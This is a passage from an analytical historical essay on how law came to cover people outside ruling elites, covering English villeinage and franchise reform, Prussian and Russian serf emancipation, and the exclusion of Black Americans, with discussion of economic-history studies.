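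The law of free landholders left out many people. A survey of 1279, which covers only about 6 per cent of England, recorded villeins holding 40 per cent of the land and free tenants 28 per cent. The Black Death of 1348–49 killed at least a third of the population, and labour became scarce. Parliament capped wages and made refusing work an offence. During the Peasants' Revolt of 1381, rebels demanded an end to villeinage. Richard II gave them charters of freedom but cancelled them within weeks, once his supporters had regained control. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor distrust promises because elites can withdraw them in this way.

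A shortage of tenants did more for villeins than revolt did. Over the next century, it led lords to stop enforcing most of the old obligations. Villein land became copyhold, so called because the tenant's proof of title was a copy of an entry in the manor court's records. The royal courts began to hear copyholders' claims in the late fifteenth century, and by the early seventeenth century most copyholders could defend their land there. North and colleagues follow the legal historian A. W. B. Simpson, who thought the common law judges wanted cases, and fees, that were going to a rival royal court, the Chancery. If he is right, copyholders gained this protection because they could pay for it and two sets of judges competed for their cases, and no one in the elite had to decide to share its law.

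### How the great landholders secured their own estates

Ordinary freeholders often had safer titles to their land than the greatest lords. Inheritance rules were so intricate that a lord could usually find some claim to a neighbour's estate. He could occupy the land with armed followers and then bribe or frighten the jury. Parliament passed law after law against these practices, with little effect until about 1600. North and colleagues argue that unclear titles were useful to the elite as a whole because they let land pass to whoever was gaining power. Sometimes this system failed and the lords went to war.

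When someone who held land directly from the king died leaving a child as heir, the king also took control of the estate and could sell the right to manage it. From 1540 a special court handled this. It kept only about a quarter of what buyers finally paid, and the rest went to courtiers and officials. When ministers began to run the court for revenue in the 1590s, its support in Parliament collapsed.

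Parliament abolished the court and the old military obligations for good in 1660. To compensate the king, the House of Commons narrowly chose a tax on beer and other drinks over a tax on land. The great landholders thus freed their estates from the crown's claims, and everyone who drank beer paid for it. The same act left copyholders' obligations to their lords in place.

### Binding the crown in 1688–89

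Under Charles II and his brother James II, Parliament was divided between Tories, who generally supported the king, and Whigs, who opposed him. James alienated both. In 1688 the Dutch prince William of Orange invaded with encouragement from both, and James fled. Parliament gave the crown to William and his wife Mary, together with a declaration that the king could not suspend laws or raise taxes without its consent.

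North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that this settlement made the government's promises believable. Earlier kings had forced subjects to lend and changed the terms afterwards, and in 1672 Charles II had stopped repaying his bankers. After 1689 the king needed a new law to alter a debt, and many of his lenders had friends in Parliament. Judges soon gained protection from dismissal. A king who broke these rules also risked being deposed, as James II had been.

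North and Weingast's main evidence is government borrowing. Debt rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent of national income in less than a decade. Lenders charged around 14 per cent interest in the early 1690s but only about 3 per cent by the 1730s. Since the government was borrowing far more at lower interest rates, lenders must have come to trust it more.

Pincus and Robinson (2011), in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, reply that Parliament rewrote few rules in 1689, and that much of what it declared was old, including the demand for frequent parliaments. In their view the balance of power had shifted, with party ministers now making policy in place of the king's private advisers. The Whigs among these ministers had a programme for modernising the economy. Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, stresses the long war with France that followed, which made the government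 build up its taxes, administration and financial institutions.

Gregory Clark, in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), studied private investors rather than lenders to the state. If property had become much safer in 1688, people should have accepted lower returns on land from then on, but he found no such fall. This is strong evidence against the idea that 1688 made private property safe from the crown. It is not evidence against North and Weingast's narrower claim about public debt, which private returns cannot test.

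For law among the elite, it matters whether the settlement bound William because he had accepted a rule or because he needed money. Parliament has met every year since 1689, and in the early years William had little choice but to call it, since only Parliament could pay for his war. Pincus and Robinson's account fits this better, since the king kept the bargain while he depended on Parliament.

### Was the criminal law also for the poor?

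Once Parliament had secured its members' property against the king, it also passed laws to protect that property from the poor. About 50 crimes were punishable by death in 1688 and more than 200 by 1820, most of them offences against property. Executions did not rise in proportion, because the king pardoned about half of those condemned.

The historian Douglas Hay explained this gap in *Property, Authority and the Criminal Law* (1975). The gentry had no police force and distrusted a standing army, so they had to govern by other means. Judges wore scarlet robes and put on a black cap to pass sentence of death. A condemned labourer then needed a respectable man to ask for mercy, and if he was pardoned, his whole family owed that man gratitude. On Hay's account, mercy strengthened the gentry as much as hangings did, and so did the occasional punishment of a great man. Earl Ferrers was hanged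 in 1760 for murdering his steward, and for decades people could cite the case as proof that the law spared nobody.

Hay's teacher E. P. Thompson agreed that the rich used the law for their own ends. His *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) is a study of the Black Act of 1723, which made hunting deer in disguise and many other acts capital crimes. But Thompson thought that law could win people's consent only if it looked independent of the powerful, which required it to be just at least some of the time. Forest dwellers fought over grazing and timber rights in the courts and sometimes won, so rulers who governed through law had to accept some defeats under it. Thompson therefore called the rule of law "an unqualified human good", which shocked many of his fellow Marxists.

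Court records can partly test these views, because victims of crime usually had to bring prosecutions themselves. In *Decision-Makers and Decision-Making in the English Criminal Law* (1984), Peter King found that most prosecutors in Essex were farmers, tradesmen and craftsmen, but a substantial minority were labourers. Appeals for mercy emphasised the convict's youth and good character more than his connections. The labourers' prosecutions support Thompson's claim that the poor could use the law, and the appeals weaken Hay's account of pardons as a tool of patronage.

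However, most of these cases were thefts, and a labourer who prosecuted a thief was usually not challenging anyone powerful. We can learn little from the records about poor men who considered suing their landlords and decided against it. Hay's claims about who wrote the laws are better supported. Under the game laws, for instance, most farmers could not legally shoot a hare on the land they farmed. Thompson's mechanism works only where rulers need people to believe them, as the eighteenth-century gentry did because they had so little force of their own.

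### Riots and the Reform Act of 1832

Before 1832 a few landowners could choose the MPs for many small boroughs, while Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds had no MPs of their own. In the late summer of 1830 farm labourers in Kent began to smash threshing machines, which took away their winter work. The riots spread across southern and eastern England, and people sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". A Whig government came to power that November and proposed to reform Parliament. When the Commons obstructed its bill, the government called an election in spring 1831 and won a large majority.

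Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck used this sequence to test the theory that fear of revolution extends the vote. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), they counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies between the elections of 1830 and 1831, and compared the counts with the share of each constituency's seats won by reformers in 1831. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more reformers, and the link remained when Aidt and Franck allowed for differences between constituencies, including earlier political leanings.

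This is good evidence that local unrest changed votes, but it does not show why. Voters may have feared the labourers or felt sorry for them. Voting was also public, so some of the change may reflect what landlords wanted. And the people who finally had to give way were the king and the House of Lords, not the voters of 1831.

In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck later studied how members of Parliament voted in March 1831, when the Commons approved the first reform bill in principle by 302 to 301. Members were more likely to vote for the bill if there was peaceful campaigning and public support for reform, or if they had something to gain, such as extra seats for their county. Violence in towns had some influence, but the study detected none from the rural Swing riots. The Swing riots therefore seem to have influenced voters but not the politicians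 already in office.

North and colleagues treat the 1832 Reform Act as a bargain within the elite. It moved seats from 86 small boroughs to the industrial towns and the counties. It gave the vote to copyholders whose land was worth enough, who had been excluded because of their type of title, not because they were poorer than freeholders. The act also suited the Whigs, who had been out of office for most of the previous fifty years and had less to lose than the Tories from abolishing seats that patrons controlled.

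But the act also gave the vote in towns to men who occupied property worth £10 a year, many of them shopkeepers, and the theory of a bargain within the elite does not easily explain why. After the act, roughly one man in five in England and Wales could vote. The Swing rioters did not gain the vote, and the courts had tried nearly 2,000 of them, of whom 19 were hanged and almost 500 sent to Australia. If fear of revolt mattered, it led the elite to win over the middle class rather than the rioters.

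### Registering companies and voters

Reform gave businessmen more influence in Parliament, and they used it to get general laws for companies. Since 1720 a business that wanted to be a corporation had needed its own act of Parliament or royal charter, and existing firms usually lobbied against new rivals. In 1825, a boom year, 624 companies applied to Parliament and only a few succeeded. From 1844 founders could form most kinds of company by registering them with an official. The company could then own land, sue in its own name and issue shares. In 1855–56 Parliament added limited liability, so shareholders risked only the money they had invested.

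North and colleagues count about 700 companies before the act and 1,639 provisional registrations in the fourteen months after it. Comparing these figures overstates the change, because more than 900 of the companies that registered had existed before the act, and many provisional registrations led to nothing. But the act did introduce a new principle, that founders no longer needed to know anyone in Parliament.

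Workers waited longer for the same treatment. Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799 and lifted the ban in 1824, but the courts still regarded many unions as unlawful restraints on trade. In 1867 judges ruled that a union could not use a law protecting friendly societies' funds to recover money from a dishonest official. Unions could not register and safely hold property until 1871. The 1844 rule was impersonal in Wallis's sense, but it applied to businesses and mainly served people with money to invest.

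The 1832 act also required voters to register. Robert Peel, the Conservative leader, saw that a party could win elections by registering its supporters, and the Whigs had to copy him. North and colleagues trace Britain's modern mass parties to this clause, though nobody had intended it to create them. Lamoreaux and Wallis add that government business gradually crowded out members' own bills until, by 1900, bills granting particular favours had almost disappeared.

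Competition between these parties explains the next two reforms better than fear does. In 1866 the Liberals proposed a modest extension of the vote, split over it, and fell from government. That summer a crowd pulled down the railings of Hyde Park after the authorities closed it to a reform meeting. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservative minority in the Commons, passed a much wider reform. He accepted one radical amendment after another to keep the bill alive and deny the Liberals the credit. Most male heads of household in the towns could now vote. In 1884 a Liberal government extended this rule to the countryside, where it expected labourers to support it.

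The Hyde Park crowd may have made delay look risky, but it does not explain why Disraeli extended the vote further than the Liberals had proposed. Rural labourers were mostly quiet in 1884, when many of them gained the vote. About a third of men could vote in 1880, and about twice as many could after 1884. The remaining men, and women over 30 who met a property test, could not vote until 1918.

### When leaving a job was a crime

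For most of this period, breaking a contract of employment was a civil matter for the employer and a crime for the worker. The rule goes back to the wage laws that followed the Black Death, and an act of 1823 applied it to manual workers generally. Magistrates, who were often employers themselves, could order an employer to pay wages he owed, but they could send a worker who left before his contract ended to prison for up to three months with hard labour.

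Hay later studied this law too. He found that eighteenth-century workers often went to magistrates to recover unpaid wages, and often succeeded, but that the law increasingly served employers in the nineteenth century. Between 1858 and 1875, magistrates in England and Wales heard roughly 10,000 prosecutions of workers a year. The record here supports Hay's view of the law more than Thompson's.

Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman's *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013) examines when employers used this power. If a coal miner has agreed to work for a year at a fixed wage and the price of coal then jumps, other mines offer more, so he is tempted to leave and his employer has more reason to stop him. Prosecutions should therefore rise in booms. To test this, Naidu and Yuchtman collected the yearly number of prosecutions in each district from 1858 to 1875 and compared districts that specialised in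 textiles, iron or coal with other districts as the prices of those goods changed. National or world markets set these prices, so local disputes could not have caused the changes.

Prosecutions rose in all three industries when demand for labour rose. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875, wages grew faster and followed demand more closely in counties that had seen more prosecutions. Naidu and Yuchtman conclude that the law had kept wages lower but steadier. A worker who could not leave in a boom could more credibly ask for a secure wage in a slump, so some workers may have gained something.

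The study measures prosecutions, not threats, so it probably misses many workers who stayed in their jobs because they feared prosecution. The wage result also rests on a single national change, which came as the economy was entering a long slump. Comparing counties helps, but other conditions may have changed faster in counties with many prosecutions. The finding about booms is more secure because it draws on many price changes in three industries.

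It also fits poorly with the idea that workers gain rights when employers need them most. A labour shortage made it easier for workers to leave, and employers responded by using the law to stop them. Scarcity had helped villeins after 1350 because lords competed for tenants and Parliament's controls were hard to enforce. Victorian employers, however, had magistrates and police who could bring a runaway worker back.

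Acemoglu and Wolitzky interpret the end of this system as support for their model. They write that an 1867 act abolished whipping and imprisonment, which made employers' privileges harder to enforce and equal law more acceptable. But the act replaced prison with fines only in ordinary cases. Magistrates could still imprison workers for up to three months for breaches they judged "aggravated", and employers went on prosecuting in large numbers into the boom of the early 1870s, so they were still able to use the law when Parliament took it away.

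The extension of the vote explains the timing better. Many skilled workers in the towns could vote from 1868, and trade unions campaigned against the law and questioned candidates about it before the election of 1874. Disraeli won that election, and the next year his government made breach of contract a civil matter for both workers and employers. It kept criminal penalties only in special cases, such as a walkout by gas or water workers that would cut off a town's supply.

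## Prussia and Russia: serfs brought under general law from above

Serfdom in Prussia and Russia lasted into the nineteenth century, and in both countries the monarch ended it by decree after a military defeat, whereas no single law ended villeinage in England. The elite in both countries was the monarch, his senior officials and the landed nobility. Neither country yet had a parliament that could bind the ruler.

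### What serfdom meant in law

A Russian serf owed his lord unpaid work, payments in money or goods, or both, and the lord could change the amount almost at will. A law code of 1649 made it a crime for serfs to move away. The lord could flog or imprison them, exile them to Siberia, and sell them with or without land. From 1767 a serf who complained to the ruler about his lord risked flogging and penal labour. In 1858 serfs made up about 43 per cent of the peasants in European Russia. Most of the others lived on state land, where they paid fixed dues and had more freedom to own property and change occupation.

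Prussian serfs on noble estates needed the lord's permission to leave or to marry, and their children often had to work for some years as servants in his house. The lord appointed and paid the judge who heard cases on the estate. Unlike Polish serfs, many Prussian peasants could sue their lord in the king's courts. But what a serf owed still depended on which lord he had, so he lived largely under what Lamoreaux and Wallis call identity rules.

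### Prussia: freedom first, release from dues later

Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, and the peace treaty of 1807 took about half its territory and imposed a heavy tribute. For a few years, reforming officials prevailed over the nobility. Their edict of October 1807 ended personal subjection from 1810. It also let commoners buy noble estates, partly to bring money into an economy burdened by the tribute. Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues (2024) write in *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation* that the edict granted equality before the law. But lords kept their courts for another four decades, and most peasants still owed labour for the land they farmed.

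Prussian peasants had to compensate their lords for release from their dues. Under a law of 1811, those without hereditary rights to their land could become its owners by giving the lord between a third and two thirds of it. The nobility regained its influence after Napoleon's defeat, and in 1816 the government excluded peasants with small plots from the 1811 law. A law of 1821 allowed the majority, who had hereditary rights, to buy themselves out for 25 times the yearly value of their dues. If the two sides disagreed, an expert set the price, but the local mediators were usually close to the noble landowners who dominated the county assemblies.

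Freed peasants could not easily leave, either. Until 1842, anyone who wanted to settle in another municipality needed a permit. They also had to pay that municipality a large admission fee, which remained after 1842.

Revolution broke out in Berlin in March 1848. The government abolished the lords' courts in January 1849, and in 1850 a new law let peasants with small plots buy out their dues. Lords kept police powers on their estates until 1872. A law of 1854, in force until 1918, made it an offence for farm workers to leave a job without legal cause, much as English law then did.

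### Russia: free peasants in separate courts

Russia lost the Crimean War of 1853–56, and in 1861 Tsar Alexander II gave all serfs personal freedom at once and free of charge. They could now marry without permission, own property, sign contracts and represent themselves in court.

Landowners drafted the charters that fixed how much land the peasants would get and what they would pay to use it. The government appointed "peace arbitrators" from the nobility to check the charters. The novelist Leo Tolstoy, who was one of them, complained that people wanted to thrash him. Peasants had not signed about half of the 73,195 charters in force at the start of 1863. When peasants bought the land, the state advanced most of the price to the landowner, and the village commune had to repay the state over 49 years. A former serf could not leave the commune until he had paid off his share.

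Most peasants' lawsuits went to separate peasant courts. In each *volost*, a district of several villages, peasants elected judges from among themselves to hear small lawsuits and minor offences, largely according to local custom. These judges could sentence a man to twenty strokes of the birch until 1904, decades after nobles and merchants had become exempt from flogging. General courts with juries opened after 1864, and peasants could use them for larger cases. But in 1889 the government put the volost courts under "land captains", officials drawn mostly from the local nobility. General rules for all peasants had thus replaced their lords' personal power, but these rules gave peasants a lower legal status than everyone else.

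### Defeat and the need for soldiers

Some Prussian officers argued that free peasants would fight better, and in 1814 the state made military service compulsory for all young men. The military argument fits the edict of 1807 well enough, but it does not explain why the government later narrowed the terms of release while conscription continued in peacetime. Some of the peasants who lost their chance to buy out their dues in 1816 had presumably just fought against Napoleon. Since the state could conscript men by law, it did not have to grant them rights in return for service.

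In Russia, serfdom limited the size of the army. A serf who became a soldier served for up to 25 years and left his lord's control for good. A modern reserve needs men who train for a few years and then go home until a war begins, but under serfdom every such man would have gone home free. Dmitry Milyutin, a general who later became war minister, made this argument in 1856. Peasants also connected military service with freedom, and during the Crimean War many tried to move because of a false rumour that joining the militia would free them.

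Milyutin's memorandum is direct evidence of a military motive for the reform, though Russia did not introduce short military service for men of all classes until 1874. The Crimean defeat had also exposed the country's economic backwardness, so the timing of the reform cannot show whether military or economic motives mattered more.

### Did lords gain from free workers?

Some lords may have freed their serfs because free workers made them richer. Ashraf and colleagues first based this argument on skills, in *Capital-Skill Complementarity and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation* (2017). Machines earn more for their owner when skilled people operate them, but people have little reason to learn a skill if a lord takes the proceeds. The 2024 version puts more weight on effort and care. People do careful work worse when they are afraid, and an owner would need many skilled overseers to watch people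 doing different tasks.

In their model, a lord takes everything a serf produces beyond the cost of feeding him. Once the serf is free, the lord must pay a wage and keeps only the share of output that goes to owners of capital. Emancipation pays the lord if

αY(free) > Y(serf) − c

where Y is output per worker, α is the owner's share and c is the cost of feeding a serf. Suppose α is one half, c is 1 and workers respond strongly to pay. On an estate with little equipment, a serf produces 4 and the lord keeps 3. A free worker would produce about 5.5, but the lord would get only 2.7, so he keeps his serfs. With more equipment, a serf produces 10 and the lord keeps 9. A free worker now produces about 25, which gives the lord 12.6. Better equipment raises the wage that careful work can earn, and only the free worker has a reason to respond.

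Ashraf and colleagues tested the argument on 261 Prussian counties. They had no direct figures for the industrial capital that lords owned, so they used the number of water mills per 1,000 people in 1819. Nobles owned nearly all the mills, and counties with more mills later had more factories and steam engines. They measured emancipation by the number of buy-outs under the 1821 law up to 1848, as a share of the rural population. This share averaged 6 per cent and ranged from zero to 52 per cent.

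Serfs gained their freedom faster in counties with more mills. A county one standard deviation above the average in mills had an emancipation rate about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, after controlling for geography, towns, schooling, uprisings and other factors. Serfs in such counties also paid less for their release. This helps to rule out the explanation that serfs near industry bought their freedom sooner because they had better jobs to go to, since they would then have been willing to pay more and the price should have been higher. The argument also fits the behaviour of Johann Gottlob Nathusius, a manufacturer who made a fortune in tobacco and bought three estates in 1810–11. His daughter wrote that he insisted on cheap terms for the peasants.

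The result for speed shrank by more than 60 per cent and was no longer distinguishable from zero when Ashraf and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same province, although the result for price survived. They argue that such comparisons discard useful variation in a measure that is already rough. That may be right, but grain mills are very different from factories, and regions with many mills may have differed in other ways. Counties that freed more serfs also had more skilled workers in 1849 and higher literacy in 1871, as the skills argument predicts, but skilled serfs may have found it easier to pay.

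The test also covers only how fast lords gave up labour dues after the state had already ended personal subjection. It has no bearing on the courts, which lords with many mills kept until 1849, as other lords did.

The evidence that free people produced more is stronger for Russia. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, compared provinces where most peasants had been serfs with provinces where few had, before and after 1861. In an average province, abolition raised the grain harvested per unit of seed by 16.5 per cent and industrial output by 48 per cent, beyond existing trends. Army recruits from former serf estates who were born after the reform were about 1.35 centimetres taller than those born before it, which suggests they ate better as children. In the published version (2018), they describe the change as a significant but partial catch-up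 with provinces that had relied on free labour.

They attribute the rise in yields to peasants' incentives rather than to machines or skills. Under serfdom, a peasant who grew more grain could expect his lord to raise his dues the next year, so he had little reason to try. The reform fixed the dues. Yields rose only in provinces where lords had not already kept dues steady, judging by how readily peasants agreed to their charters. This measure is indirect, since peasants may also have signed because the terms were good. The later transfer of land to communes cancelled nearly half of the gain, probably because many communes periodically redistributed the land, so a family that improved its plot might lose it.

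Russian nobles did not free their serfs to obtain these gains. Most accepted the reform reluctantly, because serfdom was profitable for them. Freeing serfs can raise total output a good deal and still leave their lord worse off, because he loses most of what he used to take from them.

### Fear of revolt

In 1856 Alexander warned the nobles of Moscow that if the government did not abolish serfdom, the peasants would eventually do so themselves. His private reactions to his advisers' reports show that he feared a peasant revolution. *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen 2015) examined whether the 1861 reform reduced peasant unrest. It used a chronicle of unrest that Soviet historians had compiled from police and government archives, with 3,615 events in 45 provinces from 1851 to 1871. Peasants on state land were the comparison group, because the reform did not apply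 to them.

In 1861–62, former serfs refused to work, pay or accept the terms of their freedom about eight times as often as in the previous decade, an increase of about eight refusals a year in the average province. Theft and violence roughly quadrupled. There was no such rise among state peasants. In Chernigov province, more than 26,000 peasants protested against their landlords, and armed villagers attacked the troops sent to stop them. The army used more than 80 regiments to restore order across the empire.

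The chronicle is biased because its compilers wanted to show peasant struggle and officials reported on the countryside more often between 1858 and 1863. Finkel and colleagues therefore repeated the test, first with only the archive that held the political police's records and then with only the years 1858–62. The increase was smaller in both tests but still large.

Of the 387 disturbances over emancipation, 350 were about its terms. Landowners used the charters to keep the best fields, and unrest was worst where the soil was fertile. In later work, Finkel and Gehlbach argue more generally that reform provokes rebellion when a weak state leaves its implementation to local people with a stake in the old system. From 1863, refusals fell to about a fifth below their level before the reform. The army certainly contributed to this decline, and the settling of the charters may have too. These findings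 count against the idea that a concession quickly brings peace. They don't show whether fear produced the concession, but Alexander's own words suggest that it did, at least in part.

Peasants also gained less power where they had been more threatening. In 1864 the tsar set up elected local councils called zemstvos. Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues found in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* that peasants got fewer seats in districts with a history of unrest. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which people who can often threaten revolt can rely on informal concessions and so do not need lasting power. Officials may also have been unwilling to give seats to peasants they considered dangerous, which would produce the same pattern.

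In the Prussian county data, local uprisings account for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation in emancipation, compared with about 11 per cent for mills. But a comparison between counties cannot detect the effect of a threat to the whole country. Within two years of the 1848 revolution, the Prussian government abolished the lords' courts and opened buy-outs to the poorest peasants. After the 1905 revolution in Russia, the tsar cancelled the remaining land payments, and in 1906 he removed many of the special legal restrictions on peasants. Fear of revolt explains these last steps better than the need for soldiers or skilled workers.

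### If machines no longer needed skilled workers

The skills argument depends on a free worker's effort making the owner's equipment more valuable. Suppose instead that machines produce the same amount whoever works beside them. The owner then earns only what his machines produce if his workers are free, but if they are serfs he also keeps whatever each one produces beyond the cost of feeding him. As long as that surplus is positive, coercion is profitable, however many machines he buys. If workers produce less than they cost to feed, the owner gains by letting them go, but he has no economic reason to give them courts or schools.

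Between these extremes are machines that still need workers, but not careful ones. Ashraf and colleagues cite an older argument that slavery survived on American cotton plantations, where owners could extract the work through fear, and declined in the vineyards and olive groves of the ancient Mediterranean, where the work needed care. By this argument, machines that simplify work would make coercion more attractive. The argument also assumes that supervision is expensive, so machines that let an owner supervise skilled workers cheaply, including AI systems, would have the same effect.

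Between 1816 and 1819, serfs on Russia's Baltic coast gained personal freedom but no land. They went on working for their former lords as hired labourers and depended on them completely, so the lords had little need to keep them by force.

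## The United States: general laws for white citizens, and the long exclusion of Black Americans

The United States began a civil war over slavery in 1861, six weeks after Alexander II freed Russia's serfs. The American elite was far larger than Russia's. Nearly all white men could vote by 1850, so governments had to take millions of them into account, although rich slaveholders led the southern states. Almost 4 million slaves and about half a million free Black people had no such influence. By then, white Americans were replacing special favours with general laws among themselves, and some of the documents that did this also excluded Black people.

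### How Indiana gave up special favours

In the year before Indiana adopted a new constitution, its legislature passed 550 acts. *Economic Crisis, General Laws, and the Mid-19th-Century Transformation of American Political Economy* (Lamoreaux and Wallis, 2020) found that about half of them dealt with a single town or county, for instance by letting it borrow money or set an official's salary. Nearly 40 per cent benefited named people or organisations, mostly by granting valuable privileges such as corporate charters.

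Indiana got into debt in the same way. In the 1830s the promoters of a canal across the state won votes for it by adding smaller projects in other districts, which made the scheme enormous. The state sold about $5 million of its bonds on credit to a New Jersey bank, which was to pay $500,000 every six months. The bank defaulted in 1839, and Indiana then defaulted, as did seven other states and a territory.

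Indiana's constitution of 1851 banned special laws on 17 subjects, including divorces, name changes, roads and the punishment of crimes. On other subjects, laws had to be "general and of uniform operation throughout the State" wherever a general law could apply. The constitution also barred the legislature from giving any citizen a privilege that did not belong to all citizens on the same terms. The number of laws per session fell from between 300 and 550 to about 150, and the share that were general rose from a tenth to more than half.

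Many states already had general incorporation laws like the one Britain passed in 1844. In *States, Not Nation*, Lamoreaux and Wallis (2021) argue that these laws did little by themselves, because legislatures went on giving better charters to their friends. Constitutional bans ended this practice, and most of the remaining states adopted rules like Indiana's in the 1870s. Congress kept passing many private bills until 1946.

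Lamoreaux and Wallis trace the reform to the resentment of white men who could already vote but had missed out on favours. These men elected the delegates who rewrote the rules.

### Article 13

Article 13 of Indiana's 1851 constitution, reproduced in Teaching Legal History's *Negroes and Mulattoes*, barred any "negro or mulatto" from entering or settling in the state. It voided contracts with Black people who came anyway and set a fine of $10 to $500 for employing them. The state was to spend the fines on "colonization", which meant sending Black people to Africa. Voters decided on the article separately from the rest of the constitution, as Governor Joseph Wright instructed in *Proclamation by the Governor of Indiana, February 25, 1851*. About 80 per cent approved it, according to Indiana Public Media's *The Slavery Question*.

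The roughly 11,000 Black people already living in Indiana could stay, but Indiana History Blog's *The Indiana General Assembly (1850-1865)* notes that the constitution denied them the vote. Oregon went further in 1859 with a constitution that also barred Black newcomers from owning land or bringing lawsuits. 50 Constitutions' *Free Negroes and Mulattoes* shows that this clause remained in the text until 1926.

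Article 13 was consistent with the demand for general laws because it applied to every Black newcomer in the same way. It was an impersonal rule in Wallis's sense, and the courts enforced it as one. In *Barkshire v. State* (1856), prosecutors charged Arthur Barkshire with harbouring his wife, who had moved from Ohio in 1854. Indiana's supreme court upheld his conviction and treated the marriage as a void contract. The same court struck the article down in *Smith v. Moody* (1866), after the Civil War had changed who counted as a citizen. It held that a Black man born in Ohio was a citizen, so Indiana could not keep him out.

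### Slaves as property in court

Southern judges took great care over white people's rights in slaves. In North Carolina, Elizabeth Jones hired out a slave named Lydia to John Mann. When Lydia ran from a whipping, Mann shot and wounded her. A jury of white men convicted him of battery, and the judge fined him five dollars. In *State v. Mann* (1829) the state's supreme court overturned the conviction. Judge Thomas Ruffin wrote that a master needed absolute power "to render the submission of the slave perfect", and that a man who hired a slave had the same power while he held her. But he did not disturb Jones's right, under the ordinary law on hired goods, to sue Mann if the wound had permanently lowered Lydia's value.

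Ruffin was one of the largest planters in his part of the state. NCpedia quotes his admission that the case set a judge's feelings as a man against his duty as a magistrate. According to NC Anchor, historians know of few later cases that gave a hirer the full power of an owner. The same court softened its position in 1834, when it ruled that a slave who killed an overseer after the overseer had shot him was guilty of manslaughter, not murder.

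Statutes also restricted an owner's right to free a slave, and because of them a plaintiff who claimed to be free lost in the Supreme Court of North Carolina's *Bryan v. Wadsworth* (1835). Slaveholders as a group wanted few free Black people around them, so the law stopped individual masters from adding to their number, much as Sparta may have stopped citizens from freeing their own helots.

Dred Scott's case extended this reasoning to the whole country. His owner, an army surgeon, had taken him from Missouri to live in Illinois and in a northern territory, both of which banned slavery. Missouri's courts had been freeing people in his position since the 1820s, and a jury in St Louis freed Scott in 1850. Two years later the state's supreme court abandoned its own precedents and reversed the verdict. In 1857 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Black people whose ancestors had been slaves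 could not be American citizens, so Scott could not sue in a federal court. It added that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories, because this would take owners' property without due process of law, a phrase that descends from Magna Carta's promise to free men.

### Soldiers, amendments and votes

President Abraham Lincoln at first fought the Civil War only to hold the country together. Slaves who escaped to his army's lines made it harder to leave slavery alone. From 1863 the army recruited Black men in large numbers, and about 180,000 served. In August 1864 Lincoln said that giving up the positions Black soldiers held would force him to abandon the war within three weeks.

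The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in 1865. Southern legislatures responded with laws known as Black Codes, and Mississippi's required every freed person to have written proof of a job each January. Congress then passed the Fourteenth Amendment, which made everyone born in the country a citizen and promised all people the "equal protection of the laws". Most southern states refused to ratify it. In 1867 Congress put ten of them under military rule until they accepted the amendment and let Black men vote. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade any state to deny the vote because of race.

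Republicans, who controlled Congress, had their own reasons to support Black suffrage. Under the constitution, only three fifths of the slave population had counted toward seats in Congress, so the end of slavery would give the defeated South more seats. If only white southerners voted, Democrats would win nearly all of those seats. During Reconstruction (1865 to 1877), roughly 2,000 Black men held public office in the South.

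### Louisiana takes the vote back

The new rights lasted as long as the federal government was willing to defend them. In 1873, after a disputed election in Louisiana, armed white men attacked Black men who were holding the courthouse at Colfax. They killed between 60 and 150, many after they had surrendered. Federal prosecutors won convictions against three of the attackers, but in 1876 the Supreme Court threw them out, partly because it held that the Fourteenth Amendment restrained states and not private people. A year later President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the soldiers who were protecting the last Republican governments in the South, in Louisiana and South Carolina. Both governments collapsed within weeks.

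Many Black men in Louisiana went on voting for another twenty years, despite fraud and violence. In 1896 the state had 130,334 registered Black voters, and an alliance of Republicans and discontented white farmers came close to winning the governorship. In 1898 the Democrats wrote a new constitution that required voters to pay a poll tax and either pass a literacy test or own property worth $300. Men whose fathers or grandfathers could vote at the start of 1867, before any Black man in Louisiana could, were exempt from the literacy and property requirements. The number of registered Black voters fell to 5,320 by 1900 and 1,342 by 1904. The poll tax also kept many poor white men from voting, which suited the Democrats because such men had just opposed them in an election.

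None of these rules mentioned race, and the Supreme Court upheld similar Mississippi rules in 1898 for that reason. In practice the literacy test was still an identity rule, because the official giving it could choose an easy sentence for a white farmer and a difficult legal clause for a Black teacher.

Segregation laws, by contrast, named races openly and treated all members of each race alike. In *The Achievement of General Laws*, Lamoreaux concedes that the move to general laws helped to legitimate segregation, but argues that excluded groups also used the demand for general laws in court and gradually prevailed. But the lawyers who fought segregation relied mainly on the Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments, which came out of the Civil War and had little to do with reforms like Indiana's.

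### Why the question reopened

Between 1915 and 1930 about 1.5 million Black southerners moved to the North and West, and more than 4 million followed between 1940 and 1970. Northern factories needed workers, above all during the Second World War, while cotton-harvesting machines reduced the demand for farm labour in the South. Black people could vote in their new homes, so politicians in Chicago and Detroit had to consider their interests.

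The Second World War gave Black Americans bargaining power. In 1941 the union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to march tens of thousands of Black workers through Washington, and President Franklin Roosevelt banned discrimination in the defence industries to prevent it. After 1945 lawyers for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) won a series of cases, including the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. Protesters in southern cities then provoked police violence that people across the country saw on television. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

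It took federal intervention as well as court rulings to make Southern governments give way. President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to Little Rock in 1957 so that nine Black students could enter a high school. Under the Voting Rights Act, federal officials could register voters themselves in places that had kept Black people off the rolls. By 1967, the share of Black adults registered to vote had risen from about 32 per cent before the act to 59 per cent in Louisiana, and from 7 to 60 per cent in Mississippi.

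### Did migration change northern politics?

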